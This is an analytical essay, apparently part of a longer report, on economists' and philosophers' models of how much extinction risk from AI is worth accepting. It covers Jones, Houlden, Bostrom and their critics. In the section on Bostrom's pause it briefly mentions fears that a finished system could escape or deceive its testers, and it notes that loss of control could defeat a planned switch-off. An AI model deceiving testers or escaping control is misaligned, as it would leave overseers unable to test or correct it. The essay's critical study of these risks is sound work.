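where v(c) is the value of a year of life, as a multiple of what a person consumes in a year. Jones starts from a value of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Americans consume about $40,000 a year each, so v is about 6 today.

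Suppose AI raises growth to 10 percent a year. Running it for one more year makes everyone about 10 percent richer. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1 percent, that year also brings an expected loss of 1 percent of lives. Lives are valued at six times what people consume, so the loss equals 6 percent of consumption. The gain is larger, so the planner switches AI on. At a risk of 2 percent, the loss is 12 percent, and the planner never starts. The tipping point is the growth rate divided by six, or about 1.7 percent a year.

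Jones chose a growth rate of 10 percent, five times the American rate of the past 150 years, to give AI the benefit of the doubt. He admits that his extinction risks of 1 and 2 percent are "completely made up".

As AI makes people richer, v rises, because they gain less from another dollar but still have a whole life to lose. Eventually v reaches g / δ and the planner switches AI off. How long this takes depends on the shape of the utility function.

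### Why curvature matters so much

Jones uses a standard function with one main parameter, γ, which measures its curvature, or how fast extra consumption loses its value. When a person's consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half if γ is 1, to a quarter if γ is 2 and to an eighth if γ is 3. The function is

u(c) = ū + log c, if γ = 1

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), otherwise

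The constant ū makes life better than death, and Jones sets it so that v is 6 today. With a curvature of 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, and utility has no upper limit. With any higher curvature, utility can never exceed ū, however rich people become.

The first case assumes logarithmic utility, with today's consumption set to 1, growth of 10 percent a year and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. The planner runs AI until v reaches 10. Since v is 6 + log c, log c has to rise to 4, which makes people e⁴, or about 55, times richer. That takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent. The planner accepts a one in three chance of extinction because expected utility rises from 6 to 0.67 × 10, or 6.7.

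When the curvature is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c and v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57 percent. The planner switches AI off after 4.5 years, at a total extinction risk of 4 percent. Running it for 40 years would raise utility to 6.98, but with a 67 percent chance of survival, expected utility would be 4.7, less than the 6 that people have without AI. Even infinite consumption would only raise utility from 6 to 7, so no growth rate could justify an extinction risk above one in seven.

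| Curvature (γ) | Consumption multiplied by | Years of running AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

These results assume a yearly risk of 1 percent. At 2 percent, the planner never starts, whatever the curvature. Most of the drop in the accepted risk occurs by a curvature of 1.5, where it is about 8 percent.

The one-in-three figure has circulated without the rest of the table. Andrea Miotti (2026) quoted it in a June tweet, which also said that Jones would be joining Anthropic. Jones doesn't accept the gamble himself. In *AI and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, he said he had learned from the result that "I'm not log utility at all". He explained that he has no use for a third iPhone but wants more days to enjoy living in the Bay Area.

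In the model, richer people are also less willing to gamble. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and would start AI at any yearly risk below 4 percent, while someone who consumes twice the average would start it only if the risk were below 0.8 percent. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), published by SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, Jones suggested that poorer countries may be readier to take the risk. He also worried that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. In his model their wealth should make them more cautious, so if they do tolerate more risk, they would have to differ from other people in curvature or want something besides consumption.

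### When AI also saves lives

Jones's richer model adds medicine. The planner now either adopts AI for good or never does, and adoption carries a single, immediate risk of killing everyone. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100. With AI, consumption grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite at once (a "singularity"), and the death rate either stays the same or falls by half. The highest acceptable risk is

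δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI)

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With a curvature of 2, going from fast growth to infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points. The limit is half the simple model's one in seven because this model assumes people would have some growth even without AI. Halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk by more than twenty percentage points.

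This is because longer lives don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones's planner discounts each future year by 2 percent, half for impatience (after allowing for births) and half for the chance of dying. A steady life is therefore worth 1 / 0.02, or 50 years of present utility. If the death rate falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, it is worth 1 / 0.015, or about 67 years. Since 50 is three quarters of 67, a planner who ignored the extra consumption would still accept a 25 percent risk of extinction. Including the consumption raises the acceptable risk by only a few percentage points.

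A life expectancy of 200 is an ambitious assumption about what AI could achieve. The progress against cancer that Amodei forecasts would prevent about 15 percent of deaths, and with that figure the same calculation gives an acceptable risk of 7.5 percent.

Jones expected a planner who gives more weight to the future to accept less risk, and this is true if AI only makes people rich. With a curvature of 2 and infinite consumption, less discounting lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent. Many more people then live those longer lives, partly because births continue at the same rate while deaths fall.

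### Houlden's extension

Jones's simple model assumes that there is no growth while AI is off and that the planner can't make AI safer by waiting. Tom Houlden (2024) changed both assumptions in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, a post for effective altruists.

He first let the economy grow by 2 percent a year without AI and spread the risk over time. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10 percent growth with AI and a yearly risk of 1 percent, the best length of time to run AI fell from 37 years to 15. In another case, the planner no longer used AI.

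Houlden then considered a six-month pause in which safety work lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, after which AI brings 30 percent growth. The pause raised welfare only if curvature was low and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell to 0.9 percent. At best it added 3.27 percent to the value of the future. In the other cases, the delay reduced welfare by more than the added safety increased it.

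The pause does least for the people most averse to risk, because they would run AI only briefly. In Jones's simple model, with 30 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, a planner with a curvature of 2 runs AI for about 5 years. One with logarithmic utility runs it for 80 and so gains far more from lowering the yearly risk. This result depends on the planner being able to end the danger by switching AI off at the chosen time, and people who fear a loss of control expect that to fail.

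Finally, Houlden let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the risk falling by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. At the slower rate, a 5-year pause lowers a yearly risk of 1 percent to 0.6 percent, and a 13-year pause to 0.27 percent. In 2024 he concluded that pausing made sense only if the risk fell quickly and either curvature or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 he added a notice that his code had an error. It had found a pause that was better than others of similar length, but not always the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing is the best choice in some cases, so his original conclusion probably understated the case for a pause. He left the old table in place.

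Houlden warns against taking these numbers literally. He also thinks a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless someone invests in safety research at the same time.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones examines that investment in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He assumes companies will build advanced AI and asks what a society should pay to make it less dangerous. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. He compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

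However much people value survival, spending makes sense only if it reduces the risk. In the full model, the best share of GDP to spend, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, δ is now the risk of extinction over the whole period, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, about 180 years of consumption. With cautious guesses of 0.01 for η and 1 percent for δ, the right side is 0.018, and the best share of GDP to spend is about 1.8 percent.

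Jones's main case, which is less cautious, assumes that the risk is 1 percent over ten years, that half of it is removable, and that spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. He also ran 10 million simulations with different values, and the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. He gives no weight to future generations in any of these figures and uses a curvature of 2.

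The weakest part of the calculation is the effectiveness of spending, which corresponds to r in the decision rule. Nobody has measured it, so Jones has to assume a wide range of values.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make a similar argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* As Jones summarizes it, standard cost-benefit analysis can justify spending heavily on existential risks while giving no weight to future generations. American agencies already use such analysis for safety and environmental rules. By the same method, lowering the chance that everyone dies by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $10,000 per American, or about $3.4 trillion for a population of 340 million. So even optimists who give no weight to future generations need to argue that the risk is very small or that the money would not reduce it if they want to dismiss the case for safety spending.

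In *Existential AI risk* (2025), Judith Chevalier wrote that the core of Jones's conclusion "seems incontrovertible", but pointed out that he doesn't say who would do the spending. A government that counted only the benefits to its own citizens would undervalue research that protects everyone, and might hope that another country would pay for it.

An optimist who opposes a pause could accept all of this, since safety research doesn't require anyone to stop building AI.

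### What Jones himself favors

Jones doesn't conclude from his models that society should press ahead. According to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school in January, he believes that even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe justifies large and costly measures, though he isn't a "doomer" who thinks it almost inevitable. He would spend at least 1 percent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, on reducing the risk. In his San Francisco talk, Jones guessed that current spending was perhaps $1 billion.

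He also favors slowing down. He proposed taxing the chips that companies use to train AI and spending the revenue on safety research. He suggested a tax of ten times the chips' price, because 10 percent probably wouldn't change anything. He acknowledged that this would delay the best outcomes, and said he would like to cure cancer sooner rather than later. He thought the heads of the leading companies would agree to slow down if they could verify that everyone else was doing so, and that China could be part of the agreement.

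Jones's growth forecasts are also more modest than the 10 percent in his model. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarizes an essay he published that summer, in which he expects AI's capabilities to keep growing rapidly but to add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he attributes this modest effect to weak links. Production takes many steps, and if AI speeds up only some of them, the slow ones hold back the rest. The same weak links may make the dangers arrive sooner, because someone who uses AI to damage a single link, such as the financial system, can do great harm.

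This weakens the argument of an optimist who relies on the ratio g / δ. If AI added only 1 percentage point to growth, the simple model would justify starting it only if the yearly risk were below about 0.17 percent.

### What optimists need and critics reject

An optimist who wants to use Jones's models to defend a substantial risk of extinction needs either utility to be close to logarithmic or AI to save an enormous number of lives. The economist Philip Trammell, whom Houlden cites, offers a respectable argument against the ceiling on utility. He points out that someone with unlimited wealth can live better today than a thousand years ago, because there are new things to buy. If AI invents enough of them, the ceiling could rise. But the optimist would have to show that new products could be worth as much as a large chance of staying alive, which seems unlikely given the value people put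 on their safety today.

The medical argument is stronger. Jones had thought he would accept a half-percent risk of extinction, and was surprised to find that halving mortality made a 25 percent risk acceptable by his own preferences. A critic can object that the model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones notes that many people don't see the two as equivalent, and that their view would lower the acceptable risk. The planner also treats lives as interchangeable. Houlden shows that in the simple model, population growth of 1 percent a year would cancel a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, although the people added would not be the people put at risk.

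The most important objection for policy is that the richer model compares AI now with no AI ever, but a pause only delays AI. Suppose, leaving consumption aside, that the risk is 10 percent and AI would halve the death rate. Adopting AI now is worth 0.9 × 67, or about 60 years of present utility, more than the 50 years people have without it, so the planner prefers adopting it to giving it up. But if a year of safety work would lower the risk to 9.7 percent, waiting that year is worth about as much as starting at once. If the work would lower the risk any further, the planner should wait, even though the risk is far below the 25 percent cutoff. Jones recognizes that it may be best to delay AI until nobody can make it any safer, but his model leaves out the choice of launch date, which is central to Bostrom's.

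## Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

In his 2026 working paper, Bostrom asks when to launch superintelligence, whereas Jones's planner decides whether to adopt AI. Bostrom concludes that launching it within a few years would often be best for people alive today, even at a substantial risk that it kills everyone.

Bostrom doesn't think the risk is small. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make the danger widely known. In *Full speed ahead!*, a hostile reply to the paper, the mathematician Olle Häggström notes that Bostrom has not withdrawn his earlier view that premature superintelligence could well cause human extinction. Bostrom also draws no policy recommendation from his models, which show what would follow if only one group's interests mattered.

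### The surgery analogy

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who could have a bypass operation. Without it, the patient may live for several more months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. The operation might kill him at once, but if it succeeds he gains many healthy years. Whether and when to operate depends on how risky the surgery is, how fast surgeons are improving, and how much the patient values the extra years. Bostrom prefers this analogy to Hunt and Yampolskiy's comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because a roulette player who puts the gun down is safe, while people who never build superintelligence will still die, most of them within a few decades.

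The patient in this analogy stands for everyone now alive. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which judges a policy by what it does for people who already exist. An impersonal view would also count the people who would never be born if humanity died out. He leaves that view for later work, along with matters he calls arcane, such as whether the world is a simulation.

### Now or never

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Bostrom puts the average remaining life of people now alive at 40 years, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). He then supposes superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 percent of those 20-year-olds die each year, and at that rate the average person would live about another 1,400 years.

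If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6 percent. But if superintelligence added only 20 years, raising the number people could expect from 40 to 60, the limit would fall to about 33 percent.

Hardly anyone defends the option of never building superintelligence, so the harder choice is how long to wait. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a treaty with no end date, seem to favor building it eventually.

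### How long to wait

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to having an operation. A patient can wait until surgeons get better at it, but he may die in the meantime. In the model, m₀ is a person's chance of dying each year before the launch, and m₁ is the chance each year after a successful one. P is the risk that a launch today would kill everyone, and Bostrom assumes that safety research lowers P at a rate of s a year.

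Launching now gives a person (1 − P) / m₁ more years of life on average. Measured in years of life, the effects of waiting one more year are roughly

cost = m₀ × (1 − P) / m₁

benefit = 1 + s × P / m₁

The cost is the chance of dying before the launch, multiplied by the years the launch would have given. The benefit is the year lived while waiting, plus the fall in risk multiplied by the length of life after a success. People should wait as long as the benefit is larger. Multiplying both sides by m₁ and collecting the terms in P gives the rule, which is to launch once

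P ≤ (m₀ − m₁) / (s + m₀)

This is the decision rule from the start of the report applied to one more year of delay, with the fall in risk, s × P, replacing p × r.

Bostrom reaches the same result by calculus in an appendix. He writes expected remaining life as a function of the launch date and sets its derivative to zero. With a starting risk of p₀, the best date is

t = (1 / s) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)]

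The risk at time t is p₀ × e^(−s × t), and substituting this date for t gives the threshold above. If the date is negative, the best time to launch is immediately.

If m₀ is 1/40, m₁ is 1/1,400, s is 10 percent and the starting risk is 50 percent, the threshold is 0.0243 / 0.125, or about 19 percent, and the risk takes about nine and a half years to fall that far. At the start, another year of waiting loses about 17.5 years of expected life and gains about 71. When the risk reaches 19 percent, the loss and the gain are both about 28 years.

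Bostrom's table for this model covers many combinations. He states his rates as yearly percentage falls, so his 10 percent corresponds to an s of 10.5 percent. At that rate, the best wait in this example is 9.4 years and the risk at launch is 18.6 percent.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
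| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(For the 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, Bostrom printed 14.3 years. A reader on the forum LessWrong, where he also posted the paper, noticed that his formula gives 31.4.)

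In Bostrom's model, a long wait before launch makes sense only if the starting risk is high and safety research reduces it slowly but steadily. If research is very fast, the necessary work is done within a year or two. If it achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls.

These waits are too short because Bostrom treats mortality before the launch as constant, so that 1 in 40 people, or 205 million, would die in the first year. The real number is about 62 million a year, or 0.76 percent, because most people now alive will die decades from now. With m₀ at 0.76 percent, the threshold in the worked example drops from 19 to about 6 percent, and the wait grows from nine and a half years to more than 20. That wait is too long, because the people now alive will die at a faster rate as they age, so the best date probably lies between the two.

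### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds three refinements, each on top of the last. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, they change the answer as follows.

| What people care about | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 9.4 years | 19% |
| The same, with later years discounted by 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% |
| The same, with life after launch twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
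| The same, with each extra year worth less than the last | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting future years of life only modestly changes how long it is best to wait before launching, but it greatly changes the choice between launching now and never launching. At 3 percent a year, 40 expected years are worth about 18 undiscounted ones and 1,400 are worth only about 33, so the break-even risk falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. The 97 percent figure therefore depends on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year.

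A better life after the launch is a reason to launch sooner, but only up to a point. With the same discounting and the same 10 percent progress, even an infinitely good life would not justify launching at a risk above 34 percent, because waiting would still improve people's chances of reaching it. A large improvement in quality of life also reverses the effect of discounting. Raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life only gets longer, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years if life also becomes twice as good, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

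The last refinement allows for people who would value ten extra years much more if they would otherwise live to 30 than if they would otherwise live to 1,390. Bostrom bases the size of this effect on health economists' estimates, and in his main case doubling a person's years makes them about 1.67 times as valuable. Someone with these preferences would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, but would accept the gamble if the chance of death were just under 40 percent. Many people would probably want much better odds, and stronger risk aversion would lengthen the waits.

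### Why he would hurry and then pause

So far the model has assumed that people can launch superintelligence whenever they like and that safety research progresses at a constant rate. Bostrom next divides the time before launch into two phases. The first lasts until developers have a capable enough system, and the second is a deliberate pause before they deploy it.

Bostrom expects safety research to be much more productive in the second phase, the pause, because researchers can study the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the work. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause and 25 percent for the year after that. The rate then drops to 5 or 10 percent a year for five years and 2 percent after that, as researchers run out of easier problems.

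If the system already exists and the risk is 20 percent, a pause of 1.3 years on the slower of these schedules cuts the risk to about 10.5 percent, and another five years would lower it only to about 8 percent. In Bostrom's model, the best pause is therefore 1.3 years. It rises to 6.3 years for a starting risk of 80 percent and falls to zero for a starting risk of 1 percent.

Bostrom sums up his approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He would hurry through the first phase because, on the same figures, safety work removes risk faster once the system exists. If a capable system is ten years away and safety research lowers the risk by 5 percent a year until then, those ten years remove 40 percent of the risk. Sixteen months of work on the finished system would remove 48 percent. With a starting risk of 20 percent, the best plan would be to skip the ten years, if that were possible, and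 pause for sixteen months before deployment. The launch would then come 8.7 years ahead of schedule.

Bostrom's conclusion depends on fast progress at the start of the pause, and he assumes the rates of progress rather than measuring them. Amodei's comparison of weak models to bacteria supports the general idea, since it implies that researchers learn most from systems close to the dangerous ones. But Bostrom also assumes that a finished system can do no catastrophic harm until someone launches it. People who fear that such a system would escape or deceive its testers don't accept this, and for them a pause after the system is built may come too late. A pause of 1.3 years would also be longer than the few months' lead a company is likely to have.

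### Testing the system

During a pause, researchers may also learn how dangerous the system is. Bostrom models this with a system whose initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers test the system each time their work cuts the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing equals the remaining risk. If it passes the first test, the probability that its initial risk was 99 percent falls from 14 percent to about 5 percent, while the probability that it was 1 percent rises from 14 percent to about 24 percent.

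Once there are tests, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, rather than launch on a fixed date. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, this shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk at launch from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. In another, it lengthens the wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the risk from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. Tests help only if their results can affect the developer's decision to launch. They improve the expected outcome in all eight scenarios, though by less than 4 percent, partly because he assumes they are infrequent and not very sensitive.

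### The old and the young

The best launch date for the average person is a bad one for many others. In the worked example, the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Under the rule, someone who expects to live 10 more years should want to launch within a month. Someone with 60 years left should wait about 13 years, until the risk is below 14 percent. People who are ill, poor or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch.

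Prioritarianism is the view that policy should give extra weight to the worse off. Bostrom argues that this favors an earlier launch date, because the worse off include the old and the sick. People in poor countries also have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though they are younger.

What Bostrom calls the "full cup" view leads to the opposite conclusion. It holds that a person who has lived about 70 years has had a full life and gains little from more, so the young have far more at stake and the launch should come significantly later. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age because old people are often ill and lonely, which superintelligence could change. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent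 health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that it is acceptable for them to put a child's life at risk to extend their own, and many grandparents would refuse to. Bostrom grants that concern for grandchildren favors waiting, but he thinks young people's concern for their parents and grandparents roughly cancels it.

The conflict could also prolong a pause indefinitely. The people who control the launch will usually be neither very old nor very sick, so they may prefer to wait decades. Their successors may then have the same reason to wait.

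### What if people don't live 1,400 years?

Bostrom told readers he chose the figure of 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily," to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk. Several readers thought the figure should be much higher, but in the worked example, even lives of a million years would raise the threshold only from 19 to 20 percent.

If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 40, the risk threshold would be 6.7 percent, and people starting from a 50 percent risk should wait about 20 years. The case for an early launch therefore depends on superintelligence stopping or reversing aging, because if it only cures particular diseases, people will soon die of something else.

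The average also doesn't show who gets the treatment. One reader asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got it. The average remaining life would then rise by about four hours. If one person in 20 got it, the average remaining life would be 108 years and the now-or-never limit 63 percent, but the other 19 would be risking their lives for no benefit.

Other readers objected that superintelligence isn't the only way to live longer. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait. He calculates that if people became confident that a treatment would slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI at a lower risk of death than they now face over ten years. He says the same of cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. He thinks existing methods have a fair chance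 of preserving people well enough, though hardly anyone signs up. If AI systems just short of superintelligence made the world more dangerous, the best pause would be shorter because more people would die before the launch.

The models also include no outcome worse than death. One reader feared that superintelligence might instead obey a few powerful people and trap everyone else in permanent servitude. Anyone who thinks such an outcome is likely should accept less risk than Bostrom's figures allow.

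### Killing 97 percent to save 3 percent

The reader who caught the misprint also raised a moral objection. In a footnote, Bostrom writes that the risk in his models can stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. The simplest model then treats two deals as equal: a 97 percent chance that everyone dies, and the certain death of 97 percent of people so that the remaining 3 percent can live 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call the second deal monstrous, but the first is worse if future generations count even slightly, because extinction would rule out the descendants that the surviving 3 percent could have.

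Bostrom answered that the model shows only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97 percent, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. His later models add some of what this one leaves out. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the results are the same. A lottery that gives everyone an equal chance still leaves some people dead and others with enormously long lives, which matters to anyone who cares about equal outcomes.

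The first answer is correct, but the objection also applies to the later models at lower levels of risk. As the reader pointed out, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch under the timing model is when the risk is still 32 percent. The same reasoning would justify killing about a third of humanity to extend the lives of the rest. The second answer might excuse a government that merely fails to stop a launch, but not the company that launches. The third answer distinguishes the two deals, but it makes extinction look better only because it would kill everyone equally. Jones's model is open to the same objection.

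### Future people and what people want

Bostrom's choice to count only existing people changes the answer more than any of his refinements. Most earlier work on timing took the impersonal view. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), for example, Binder weighed the background risk that builds up during a delay against the one-time risk of launching. According to Bostrom's summary of the paper, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate at which safety improves has fallen to the background risk. If safety means the chance that the launch succeeds, this is the rule above with m₁ set to zero.

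The two models differ mainly in what counts as background risk. For someone who cares only about their own survival, it includes old age and heart disease, and Bostrom puts it at 2.5 percent a year. Only threats to the whole species count for someone who cares about the survival of humanity. If those come to 0.1 percent a year, an illustrative figure, people in the worked example should wait 39 years and launch at a risk of 1 percent.

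In the model, even a modest concern for future people justifies a much longer wait before launch. The same LessWrong reader reran it for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, a purely selfish person would launch after 8 months, when the risk is nearly 19 percent, and have a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Someone willing to give up a tenth of that, leaving 1,008 years, could wait about 11 years, when the risk is about 6 percent.

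Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the person-affecting view too implausible to be worth such a long analysis. He argued that, by its logic, any earlier generation should have gambled the whole human future on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the view as the whole truth, but thinks it could be one part of a more plausible one. He added that voters and governments behave more as if they cared about current citizens than about all possible future people. Habryka answered that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if they could all live out happy lives. Both are probably right about politicians, who care about future generations but much less than about their own voters. Even that limited concern undermines a model that gives future people no weight, because a small weight adds years to the recommended wait before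 launch.

Häggström suspects that Bostrom's restriction to existing people works as a "deniability clause," which lets him publish a case for speed and disown it when critics object. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving the impersonal one for a future that may never come. The charge is partly fair. Bostrom states the restriction clearly, even in his subtitle, but in his conclusion he calls surgery the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence without repeating that this holds only if future people don't count. Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *AI #156 Part 2*, an issue of his AI newsletter, where he headed his section on Bostrom's paper "A Very Bad Paper" and called it highly disappointing.

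The models also leave out much of what existing people want for themselves. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that ordinary people want the world not to end and to live in a world they understand, and a count of healthy years includes neither wish. Bostrom replied that AI might help people understand the world, and that the wish for humanity to survive belongs in the separate analysis he had put off. But people alive now have that wish, so a model of their interests should include it.

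Häggström imagines asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He expects disbelief at the question, not an answer of 95 percent or even 1 percent. Someone could reply that people are confused about their own interests and would accept the gamble if they thought it through. Häggström calls this paternalism, which he accepts in some forms but not when it could get everybody killed. Bostrom's models can show at most that a gamble would be good for people on average, and Häggström complains that the paper doesn't mention their consent.

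## Who may accept a risk for everyone

Häggström's complaint about consent applies to others besides Bostrom. Several people who work on AI have said, more or less openly, what chance of catastrophe they would accept, and anyone who accepts such a risk also accepts it for everyone else.

### Aaronson's Faust parameter

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was working on safety at OpenAI when he wrote *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023. In it, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02". With 8.2 billion people alive, a 2 percent chance of killing everyone amounts to 164 million expected deaths.

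Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, treats the figure as a limit for AI development in general, below which the risk would be no reason to halt. Aaronson's definition is narrower because it weighs the risk only against gaining knowledge. Someone who also expects cures for diseases could accept more risk, while someone who thinks people would eventually find many of the answers anyway should accept less.

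Häggström also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. He doesn't give a figure for his own Faust parameter, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

Some readers thought Aaronson's 2 percent was his estimate of the danger. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (March 2023), he pointed out that he had never said this, but then gave about the same number for the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, so he favored proceeding "with extreme caution". In *On being wrong about AI*, he joked about his method, which was to take the geometric mean of the 50 percent that his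 rationalist friends might consider sane and the 0.1 percent that his other friends might.

An estimate equal to the limit will exceed it if the risk looks any worse, and Aaronson has since become more worried. In 2025, after reading a draft of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that governments needed a more cautious approach and that he wished he had reached this view earlier. On 15 September 2026, he conceded in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes. Aaronson encouraged mathematicians to move into alignment research but gave no new Faust parameter.

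### Executives who expect danger and keep building

Elon Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause, and later founded the AI company xAI. In March 2025 he put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. He kept to that estimate in an interview with The Economist in July 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'*.

Musk gave two reasons for going on. MyJoyOnline's *'Let's enjoy the ride' says Elon Musk, as AI fears mount* quotes the first, that "even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't". This is a claim that r is near zero, which someone can make while finding the risk appalling. CursDeGuvernare's *Elon Musk, interviu* reports the second, that even if there were a button to stop AI, people probably shouldn't press it, because the most likely outcome is abundance for all. A working button would make r equal to 1, so Musk was saying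 that he would probably leave a 10 to 20 percent risk in place even if he could remove it.

The most likely outcome is a poor guide here. A player will most likely survive one round of Russian roulette, but the 17 percent chance of death is within Musk's range. Abundance alone may not justify such odds either. In Jones's model with a curvature of 2, even infinite consumption justifies only a 7.1 percent risk. But a stop button sounds permanent, so Musk's answer doesn't show that he would refuse a button that only slowed AI down.

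By September he sounded more cautious. TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt* reports that when someone asked him whether everyone would be dead in ten years, he joked that everyone dies some day, but said the risks would grow without more safeguards. He wanted the leading companies to test each other's models before release, as soon as possible, and thought China might agree to this too. That month he also endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace.

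Häggström collects similar statements from Musk's rivals. In 2023 Amodei put the risk at 10 to 25 percent, and Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us." That May, both signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. By September 2026 both wanted to slow down. Neither 2023 remark amounts to accepting the risk, because people may keep building something dangerous if they believe others would build it anyway. Häggström thinks this belief is one of four motives in the industry. The others are each company's conviction that it should be first, its confidence that it can handle the danger, and commercial pressure. He adds that explaining the companies' behavior doesn't excuse it.

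### What regulators tolerate

Regulators of other dangerous technologies have published the risks they tolerate, and these are far smaller.

| Regulator | Event | Highest tolerable chance |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | A reactor accident promptly kills an average person living nearby | About 1 in 2 million a year |
| US Army Corps of Engineers | An existing dam fails and kills the person most at risk | 1 in 10,000 a year |
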